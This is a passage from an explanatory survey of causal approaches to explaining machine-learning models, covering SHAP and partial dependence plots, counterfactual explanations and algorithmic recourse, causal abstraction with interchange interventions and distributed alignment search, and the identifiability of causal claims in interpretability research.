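| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | The company advertises more to active users and after upgrades |
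| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | It is independent of the other causes of renewal |

The first three were also the features with the largest SHAP values. A finance team could still use the predictor to forecast revenue, but a manager who treated the SHAP values as advice would cut discounts and spend more on advertising. Cutting discounts would lose customers, and the extra advertising would gain none.

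Dillon and colleagues could correct the result for advertising because the data included everything that affected it. They predicted both advertising and renewal from the other features, then checked whether the parts left unexplained were related. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same method failed for discounts. It still reported a large negative effect because the data did not include customers' need for the product. In such cases the company would need an experiment, or some other source of random variation in discounts.

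### When a causal reading is justified

The unconditional average can sometimes describe both the program and the world. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) studies the partial dependence plot, a popular graph of a program's average output as an analyst sets one input to each of its values in turn. The analyst leaves the other inputs as they are in the data, so each point is an unconditional average. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for this average is the one from the drug example, which Pearl calls "back-door adjustment".

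The effect of a feature on a predictor's output can be read causally if the predictor is close to the true relationship and the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion requires that none of the other features be an effect of the feature under study, and that together they block every path by which a common cause could link that feature to the outcome. Meeting it takes knowledge of the subject, which the predictor cannot supply. The analyst also needs a suitable plot, such as the partial dependence plot.

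Their example of a predictor that fails is a teacher who estimates study time from grades. Studying raises grades, so the estimates may be good, but giving a student extra marks will not change how long they studied.

When the remaining features are effects of the one under study, holding them fixed leaves out the influence it has through them. In data on 398 car models, Japanese cars travel much further on a gallon than American ones, partly because American engines are more than twice as large on average. Zhao and Hastie treat a car's origin as a cause of its engine size, so comparing average mileage gives the total effect of origin, while holding the other features fixed leaves only a small direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show such direct effects in general. It proposes a "total dependence plot", which first uses a causal model to work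 out how the other features would respond.

Even when an explanation seems to meet the criterion, that conclusion depends on the causal assumptions behind it. Zhao and Hastie plotted house prices in 506 areas around Boston against air pollution and found that prices changed little until pollution reached a certain level, when they dropped. They relied on their own judgement for the causal assumptions and could not tell whether pollution or something missing from the data caused the drop. They recommend testing causal ideas from such plots with a carefully designed study.

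### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Counterfactual explanations tell a refused borrower how much would have to change, which feature credits do not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected, with European data protection law in mind. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. By definition, all other variables stay the same.

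Wachter and colleagues hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. They deliberately used no causal model, partly because people can use the explanation to look for mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one field need not affect the others. They also thought a company would struggle to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public.

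Both reasons are good ones for someone contesting a decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to score law students from their grades, admission test results and race. For some students, the smallest change that gave an average score involved changing both the test result and the race, which was set to "white". Students can't change their race, but the example shows that the score depends on it, which may be grounds for a complaint.

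Their hope that people could use these explanations to change future decisions is harder to defend. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, study recourse, the actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. They imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, but the applicant's total is $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would give the applicant a target of either a $100,000 salary or a $30,000 balance.

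But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U covers everything else. For this applicant, U is $2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance rises to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000. Computing a counterfactual in Pearl's sense means working out U from the actual case, changing the salary, and recomputing whatever depends on it.

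Ignoring the causal relationships between features can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation suggests that a higher altitude would increase the predicted yield. The higher site is also colder, so the prediction may not improve. They prove that changing only the features named in the explanation is in general guaranteed to work only if those features do not affect other features. They propose searching instead for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and whose full consequences reverse the decision.

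Guaranteeing recourse, meaning actions a person can take to change a model's decision, requires more causal knowledge than a company is likely to have. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a proof that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model, including its equations. It also describes a method that needs only the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, but the actions it recommends work only with high probability.

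### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

Following advice on how to reverse a model's decision may not improve the condition the model is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Taking cough drops could get a visitor admitted without making them any less infectious. Karimi and colleagues' method could recommend the cough drops, because it follows causal links between the features and requires only that the prediction change.

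König and colleagues add the real outcome Y to the causal model, with Y = 1 as the good outcome. They then search for the least demanding action a that makes P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) high enough, where x is the person's record before acting. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the search never selects an action that treats a symptom. An accurate predictor should then accept most people who improve. If the action succeeds with probability γ, a suitably accurate predictor that accepts people scoring above t will accept the person with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.9.

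They compared this method with counterfactual explanations and with Karimi and colleagues' approach on four simulated datasets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from facts such as an applicant's degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advice from both older methods was to add more GitHub activity. Applicants who did so were accepted, but almost none became more skilled. The new method's advice was to get a degree or gain experience.

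The difference in skill was almost certain in advance, because König and colleagues gave their method the correct causal model and asked it to find real improvements. They also found, less obviously, that new predictors trained on the same data usually rejected people who had followed the older advice, but still accepted nearly all of those who had really improved. This matters to applicants because companies retrain their predictors regularly. An employer that promised to honour the older advice would also have to hire people it knew were unqualified.

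Real improvement is harder for the applicant, though. Getting a degree, for example, takes far longer than tidying up a profile. König and colleagues accept that fooling a predictor may be justified if its task is morally questionable, and that their advice is of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision. If a person is refused entry to an event because the predictor associates their country with Covid, an explanation of the program that reveals this association would help them more than advice on how to get vaccinated.

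### Whether a predictor can explain a phenomenon

Scientists, similarly, may want to know how a predictor works, or they may hope to learn from it about proteins or the climate. Watson observes that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but authors often don't say whether they mean faithful to the predictor or to the process that generated the data. He thinks the resulting disputes confuse two complementary levels of description.

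Philosophers disagree about what scientists need to learn about a phenomenon from a predictor. Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the predictor to the phenomenon, rather than the predictor's complexity. In her view, if that evidence is strong, scientists can learn about the phenomenon even if they don't understand how the predictor works. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman sides with Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who criticised this position at length in 2022.

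The renewal example suggests one difficulty for Sullivan's position. The predictor forecast renewals well, and every feature was plausibly connected with renewal, but three of the largest SHAP values still misrepresented the causes. Besides evidence that the features were relevant, the company would have needed evidence about which ones cause renewal, and with that evidence it would already have had much of the explanation.

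Buijsman looks for causal explanations in a different kind of machine learning. Some systems are designed to find causal arrows in data, and others estimate the strength of an effect once a researcher has supplied the arrows. If they succeed, they provide what Woodward's account of explanation requires, but their results can be unreliable. Buijsman describes a system that was run 100 times on the same data. It found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times, and it reported in 95 runs an arrow that did not exist.

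Buijsman is less hopeful about ordinary predictors. Researchers can now extract causal equations from them, but the equations often leave out common causes or include wrong causal links, partly because predictors tend to violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy. He therefore treats these equations as a starting point for new explanations, and warns that a predictor's accuracy does not make its equations right.

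Timo Freiesleben of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy co-wrote both Molnar's and König's papers, which take a similarly conditional position. Molnar and colleagues say a researcher can interpret a predictor causally if they can defend enough assumptions about the data, the predictor and the method of interpretation. König and colleagues hold that explanations for contesting a decision should be true to the predictor, while advice on recourse should be true to the underlying process.

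Hidden common causes can also affect explanations of the program itself. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* considers predictors that take images as input. An analyst can change any pixel directly, but single pixels are rarely useful in an explanation. People would rather know whether a feature such as an enlarged heart on an X-ray led to a diagnosis. The size of the heart is not a separate input to the program, and the disease that enlarged it may have left other signs in the same image. If the program responds to those signs, the enlarged heart will be associated with the diagnosis even if it has no influence on the program.

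## The view that an explanation names an algorithm the network carries out

On the third view, an explanation is a hypothesis about the network's whole computation. It names the quantities the network computes and describes how the network combines them into an answer. An analyst with access to the network's internals can test this hypothesis by changing activations as well as inputs. For example, if a network that reads X-rays computes whether the heart is enlarged, some of its activations should hold the result, and the analyst can overwrite them and see whether the diagnosis changes.

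Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that a network's code is already a complete causal explanation of its behaviour, but one that nobody can understand. People could understand an algorithm stated in familiar terms, but it might have nothing to do with what happens inside the network. Researchers can check this with the theory of causal abstraction, which treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, one detailed and one simple. They test whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm.

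### When two causal models agree

The theory was not made for neural networks. A litre of gas contains about 10^22 molecules, yet an engineer can describe it by its temperature and pressure. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two such descriptions can both be causal models of the same system. Their answer, which they call an exact transformation, uses two maps. The first, τ (tau), turns each state of the detailed model L into a state of the simple model H, as when someone computes a temperature from the motions of the molecules. The second, ω (omega), turns each intervention on L into an intervention on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, leave out probabilities, which a deterministic network does not need, and write the condition as

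τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the values that all its variables then take.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the two sides of the equation as two procedures that must give the same answer. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the detailed model, runs it, and then simplifies the result. On the right, the researcher first simplifies the intervention and then runs the simple model. For the gas, working out how heat changes the motion of every molecule and then computing the temperature must give the same answer as reasoning about temperature directly.

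Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions on ω. Every intervention allowed on the simple model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that someone could in principle carry it out. If one intervention on the detailed model extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, the matching interventions on the simple model must be related in the same way.

Their example of a failed simplification is total cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but diet experiments gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, according to the medical consensus they cite. Suppose one diet sets LDL to 130 and HDL to 50, and another sets them to 110 and 70. The total is 180 in both cases, so a simple model that uses only total cholesterol predicts the same outcome for both diets,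 while a detailed model that uses LDL and HDL separately predicts different outcomes. No equation linking total cholesterol to heart disease can match both of the detailed model's predictions.

Whether they agree also depends on which interventions a researcher allows. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters who see some combination of two campaign advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and an advertisement has the same effect on everyone in a group. A simple model can replace the individual votes with three group totals if the researcher can only change which advertisements run. If the researcher could also set voter 3's vote, that intervention would have no clear equivalent in the simple model, because many combinations of votes give the same total.

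Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy, for two reasons. One is that probabilities can hide causal differences. For example, a lamp might be on when its switch position matches the result of a hidden coin toss. The lamp is then on half the time whichever way the switch is set. A model in which the switch isn't connected to the lamp gives the same probabilities under every intervention, so it counts as an exact transformation, even though flipping the switch would have changed the lamp every time. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another case in which the simple model loses a causal link but the transformation is still exact.

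The other reason is that a researcher may choose ω separately from τ, and a convenient choice can conceal differences between the interventions in the two models. Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions. They first dropped the probabilities, then required τ to determine ω, and then required the simple model to allow every possible intervention on its variables. They expect the strictest, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks.

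### Grouping the network's units

In a constructive abstraction, each variable X of the algorithm corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and a function π_X turns the values of that group into a value of X. The groups cannot overlap, and the researcher ignores any network variable outside them. Setting every variable in X's group to a particular value then corresponds to setting X to the value π_X gives for that combination.

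Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two matching pairs are alike, and so are two mismatched pairs. An obvious algorithm has three steps, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- b1 = 1 if the first two objects are the same
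- b2 = 1 if the last two objects are the same
- c = 1 if b1 = b2

They then build a small network by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- First layer: h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
- Second layer: k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4
- Output: y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)

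An output of 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike". The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, p, and h3 + h4 is the size of the difference within the second, q. The output is max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). If only one pair is mismatched, this is slightly above 0. If both are mismatched, the second term outweighs the first and the output is 0. The minus signs in the last layer are essential, because with +0.99 in both places the network would output 1.98 for the input (1, 0, 0, 1) and wrongly classify two mismatched pairs as "not alike".

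To match the algorithm to the network, we assign h1 and h2 to b1, h3 and h4 to b2, and the output y to c. We leave the second layer unassigned. b1 and b2 are each 1 when their two units are equal, which happens only when both units are 0.

The network gives the right answers, but so would many networks that work differently. To test whether it matches the algorithm, a researcher uses a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input but replaces the values of one group of units with those they had on a "source" input. The researcher then does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm. If the network matches the algorithm, the two results should agree. For example, the base could be (1, 1, 0, 1), whose second pair is mismatched, and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), whose second pair is equal. The researcher copies the values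 of h3 and h4 from the source run into the base run.

| | Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | Base with the source's h3 and h4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | Not alike | Not alike | Alike |
| Algorithm's b1 and b2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
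| Algorithm's answer | Not alike | Not alike | Alike |

The network's answer changes to "alike", as the algorithm predicts. Neither original run gave this answer, so the swap must have transferred something that the rest of the network combines with the state of the first pair, rather than just a finished answer.

A single swap is weak evidence, but a researcher can test every possible swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version of this network for three shapes, which has 81 possible inputs. There are 81³, or 531,441, ways to choose a base and two sources, one for each intermediate variable. They checked these combinations with code and found that the network and the algorithm always agree.

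They also show that any such match involves three kinds of simplification. The researcher drops some variables (here, the second layer), merges others into groups, and then merges values, so that every mismatch counts as "different" whatever its size. Merging values can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. For example, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red would peck at scarlet as well as crimson, so it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson.

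### From a single swap to a score

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this test into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, looks for parts of the network that could match the algorithm's variables, and tests each match with interchange interventions. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it first adds the first two and stores the sum in some location. If so, copying that location's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

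The swap tests both what the location contains and what the network does with it, so a successful result shows more than a probe or an attribution method would. A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information it detects. An attribution method would give the location a single number for its influence, which leaves open whether the location holds x, y or their sum.

Each internal state is labeled with the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input, so the researcher cannot choose the labels. If two inputs produce the same state in the network but different values in the algorithm, the match fails. This labeling gives meaning only to states the network has produced, so an arbitrary set of numbers written into h3 and h4 might correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

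Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a single variable and N inputs, it is

IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s [ network's answer for base b with the state from s = algorithm's answer after the same swap ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. A perfect abstraction has an IIA of 1. If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a score of about 0.5 is no better than chance.

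IIA is an average, so it can be high even if the algorithm is always wrong on a rare kind of input. An earlier definition, from *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), uses the largest disagreement instead. This gives a stronger guarantee, but a single failure can make the result poor.

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two networks on difficult logical puzzles. Each puzzle gave two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got 88 per cent right after further training. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 per cent. The correct answers came from an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, and BERT's internal states partly matched that algorithm. The LSTM's did not, but with such a low score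 it could hardly have been carrying out an algorithm that solves every puzzle.

### Re-expressing the network first

So far each variable has had its own set of units. Training usually doesn't produce such a tidy arrangement, since a unit may take part in storing several quantities at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead a researcher who looks only at individual units. Their example is a network that outputs "true" if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units, which rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

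- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
- The output is "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8.

The network gives the correct output for every input. The natural hypothesis is that h1 stores the first input and h2 the second. We can test this by taking (0, 1) as the base and copying h1 from the source (1, 1). The algorithm now has 1 for both inputs, so it gives "true". But in the network h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the output is "false" and the hypothesis fails.

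Two new quantities, y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 and y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2, undo the rotation. Apart from rounding, y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. If a researcher copies y1 from the source, keeps y2 from the base, and converts back to h1 and h2, the results are h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The network was storing the two inputs separately, and the first test failed because of the choice of variables.

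Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of re-expression a translation, and researchers also call it an alignment map. It is an invertible function from the network's variables to a new set, so it loses no information. The earlier switch from two activations to their sum and difference is an example. A translation always satisfies the equation for exact transformation, because an intervention on a new variable corresponds to some operation on the old ones. That operation may be more complicated than overwriting a unit. To change y1 without changing y2, the researcher has to change both h1 and h2 by amounts that depend on their current values.

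Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some minor technical conditions, their strong abstractions would always come from grouping variables. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, argue that networks provide counterexamples, because the concepts a researcher wants to change may lie along directions that do not line up with any units. There may even be more concepts than units, as when three concepts lie in the plane of two units' activations. No invertible map takes two numbers to three independent ones, so translation in this sense cannot separate all three concepts.

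### Training the rotation

In the example, anyone can see which rotation to undo. In a trained network, it has to be found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues do this with a method called distributed alignment search, or DAS. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. The remaining dimensions hold whatever the algorithm leaves out. DAS then starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations and repeats the following steps:

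1. Run the network on a base input and one or more source inputs.
2. Rotate the layer's activations from each run.
3. In the base run, replace the dimensions assigned to a variable with those from the source run.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

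The method never changes the network's own weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with billions of weights.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to do the task with two pairs of objects. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network gave the right answer even for objects it had never seen. They compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task. The first works out whether each pair matches. The second works this out only for the left pair, and the third merely stores the first object, leaving all the comparisons to the final step. These were the best scores in the network's first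 layer:

| Method | Both comparisons | Left comparison only | First object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Search over groups of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Whole units closest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

A researcher who had looked only at whole units would have concluded that the network was not using the first algorithm. DAS found a nearly perfect match by adding only a rotation. The search over units tried only neighbouring ones, and the third row shows that it missed a match with a score of 0.73, though that is still far below 1.00.

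DAS trains the match to maximise the same score used to evaluate it, which could inflate that score. The scores in the table come from the same data that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. The last column is some reassurance, because DAS had just as much freedom to find a place where the network stored the first object, and its score stayed near chance. It also failed to find the two comparisons in the third layer, perhaps because the network had already combined them by then.

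They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. They take these results as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour from nothing. The results also mean that a given IIA is less impressive in a large network than in a small one, and that a researcher should compare it with the IIA of an untrained network of the same size.

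Even a perfect score may not show what the network has stored. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car" because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain "not", the implication is reversed. DAS found a perfect match between the network and an algorithm with one variable for the relation between the words that differ and another for the presence of "not".

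They then trained a second rotation to see whether the part that matched the relation could be divided further. It could be split into one part for the identity of each word, with a score of up to 0.98. So this part of BERT stored the two words separately, and the network had not yet compared them. The network for the object task had passed the first test equally well, but its scores on this second test were near chance, which suggests that it had stored that two objects matched without storing which objects they were.

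### What it takes to carry out a computation

Philosophers had been asking for decades what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular algorithm. Early accounts required only that the system's states could be mapped to the algorithm's so that the transitions matched. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost any object would count as computing almost anything. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those between the parts of the algorithm.

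Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this reply precise. They propose that a system carries out an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some admissible translation of the system. This means that the researcher may re-express the system's variables and then group them, but every intervention on the algorithm must then have a counterpart in the system with the same effects.

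The proposal leaves open which translations are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the allowed class 𝒞 and say only that it must be "suitable". It could contain only rotations, all linear functions, or every invertible function. Most research on language models assumes that linear functions are enough, partly because later layers can easily use information stored linearly. But researchers have found small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store them in a form no linear function can separate.

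They describe a second circuit for the two-pair task, with two intermediate variables, d1 and d2. d1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. d2 is the final answer, computed from all four objects, and the output copies it. Nothing in this circuit seems to compare the second pair separately. Suppose we define b1 as d1, and let b2 be 1 when d1 and d2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This translation is invertible, and b2 is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The circuit is the original algorithm when written in terms of b1 and b2.

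To set b1 to 1, a researcher must fix d1 at 1 and also rewire d2 so that it compares only the last two objects. Many people would say that this builds the algorithm into the circuit, and that the original circuit never carried it out. Permitting only simple functions, such as rotations, excludes this case. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if every invertible function is permitted.

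Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even the unrestricted version as an account of what it is to carry out a computation, because it still provides what Woodward's theory requires. The algorithm correctly describes what would happen under each matching intervention, and a researcher could in principle use it to control the system. They place the further restrictions in an account of good explanation, where they think it matters whether the algorithm also predicts behaviour on new inputs. This keeps the definition simple, but the claim that a network carries out a given algorithm may then be true and explain very little.

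The proposal also suggests what it means for part of a network to represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria: the part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. In the hand-built network, h3 and h4 meet the first two criteria for representing whether the second pair matches. Their values differ depending on whether the pair matches, and changing those values changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts.

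The third criterion is harder to reconcile with the search for a perfect match. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because it treats one mismatched pair as if it matched. A researcher would naturally say that the network carries out the usual algorithm but misrepresents that pair. But another algorithm, with an exception written in for that pair, would have a higher IIA, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. The researcher can therefore call the answer a mistake only by preferring the simpler algorithm despite its lower IIA.

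## The view that a causal claim must be identifiable from the evidence

The tests on BERT showed that a network can match an algorithm perfectly while storing something other than the algorithm's variables. On the fourth view, a successful test explains little until the researcher says which other explanations would also have passed. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers making a causal claim about a network should state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

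The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question if someone could compute it. Everyday wording often leaves the estimand unspecified. For example, "This layer encodes sentiment" could mean that a probe can read sentiment from the layer, or that the output would change if someone altered the sentiment stored there.

Explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every explanation in the class. Suppose a researcher observes that certain activations predict refusal and wants to estimate how much overwriting them would change the refusal rate. If the activations help cause refusal, the rate would change. But an earlier layer might detect something else, such as rude wording, that affects both the activations and refusal, and then overwriting the activations might change nothing. Both explanations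 fit the observations but imply different values for the estimand, so it is not identifiable from observation alone.

### Refusal at three levels

In the refusal example, each of Pearl's levels has its own estimand. x₀ is a prompt the model complied with, h is the state of a chosen layer, and y is 1 if the model refuses.

| Level | Estimand | What the finding supports | What it does not support |
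|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Whether p(y \| h) differs from p(y) | Someone can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal, or the model represents refusal there |
| Intervention | p(y \| do(h = h̃)), compared with p(y) | Overwriting h changes the refusal rate under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the edit will work against new ways of tricking the model |
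| Counterfactual | A value h̃ for which y would have been 1 on x₀ | On this run, the change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Researchers can easily mistake control of a model's behaviour for evidence of its mechanism when they steer it, which means adding a fixed vector v to its activations at some strength α. If the model refuses more often as α grows, the researcher can use v to control refusal. Saying that the model "has a refusal variable" is a stronger claim, because v may mix refusal with other concepts or work by a shortcut that the network does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want to see that v also works on other kinds of prompt, that it affects little else, and ideally that its effects combine with the rest of the computation as a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

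### How often wording goes beyond the evidence

To measure how often published claims make this kind of leap, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 on model internals. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read each paper, extracted its empirical claims and gave each claim two scores on Pearl's scale. The first score rated the method (for example, 1 for a probe and 2 for activation patching), and the second rated the wording (for example, 1 for "correlates with", 2 for "mediates" and 3 for "encodes" or "the circuit"). A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method.

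The model collected 186 claims. One was purely conceptual, and the rest divided as follows:

| Gap between wording and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

53.5 per cent of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent. A typical one-level gap was a patching result described as "the circuit", and a typical two-level gap was a probing result described using the word "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

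The confidence interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator, which had a large effect. When seven language models classified the same claims under identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in only 42 per cent when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the search tools and human oversight it had the first time. Agreement among the seven models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The models may also share mistakes, since they were all trained on text that includes interpretability papers.

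The strict scoring rules counted "may encode" the same as "encodes", and counted "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, even if the phrase referred only to the circuit the paper reported. Reclassifying the 12 claims that had a gap only because of these rules lowered the rate to 47.0 per cent.

Even Joshi and colleagues use "encodes" inconsistently. Their instructions to annotators treat it as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the annotators' instructions, an author who followed the checklist after a probing study would therefore have a two-level gap between claim and evidence. Joshi and colleagues present their study as evidence that the field lacks an agreed vocabulary for causal claims, and it is good evidence of that, but it is weak evidence about how many of the claims are wrong.

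### Many answers from the same evidence

Matching the wording to the method would not solve the whole problem, because evidence of the right kind may still leave several answers. Joshi and colleagues show this with an autoencoder, a pair of functions trained to re-express data and then restore it. The encoder r turns an input x into hidden coordinates, the decoder q turns them back, and training reduces the loss ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any invertible function a. Replace the encoder with one that applies r and then a⁻¹, and the decoder with one that applies a and then q. The changes cancel:

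q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The loss is the same for every input, although the hidden coordinates are different.

Suppose one autoencoder for sound recordings stores the loudness of speech and the loudness of music, and another stores their sum and difference. A recording with speech at 3 and music at 1 becomes (3, 1) in the first and (4, 2) in the second, and both restore it perfectly. Raising the first coordinate by 1 makes only the speech louder in the first autoencoder, but makes both speech and music louder by half a unit in the second. A researcher therefore cannot use the loss to decide whether to label that coordinate "speech" or "total loudness".

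Statisticians have long known simpler versions of this problem. Factor analysis explains data as weighted sums of hidden factors, but if those factors have bell-curve distributions, the data determine them only up to a rotation. Two independent bell-curve factors of equal spread form a round cloud of points, which looks the same from every angle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that factors with other distributions do not have this problem. If the cloud is square, for example, its sides show the directions of the original factors. Independent component analysis recovers hidden factors by relying on distributions that are not bell curves.

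If the data can be any function of the factors, however, independence is no longer enough to identify them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then infinitely many solutions, which differ nontrivially. For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights. A person's weight rank among people of the same height is independent of height, and the two together determine weight, so height and this rank could be the hidden factors. But the hidden factors could also be weight and a person's height rank among people of the same weight.

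Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Francesco Locatello and colleagues and conclude that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions. A low reconstruction error therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has found the right variables.

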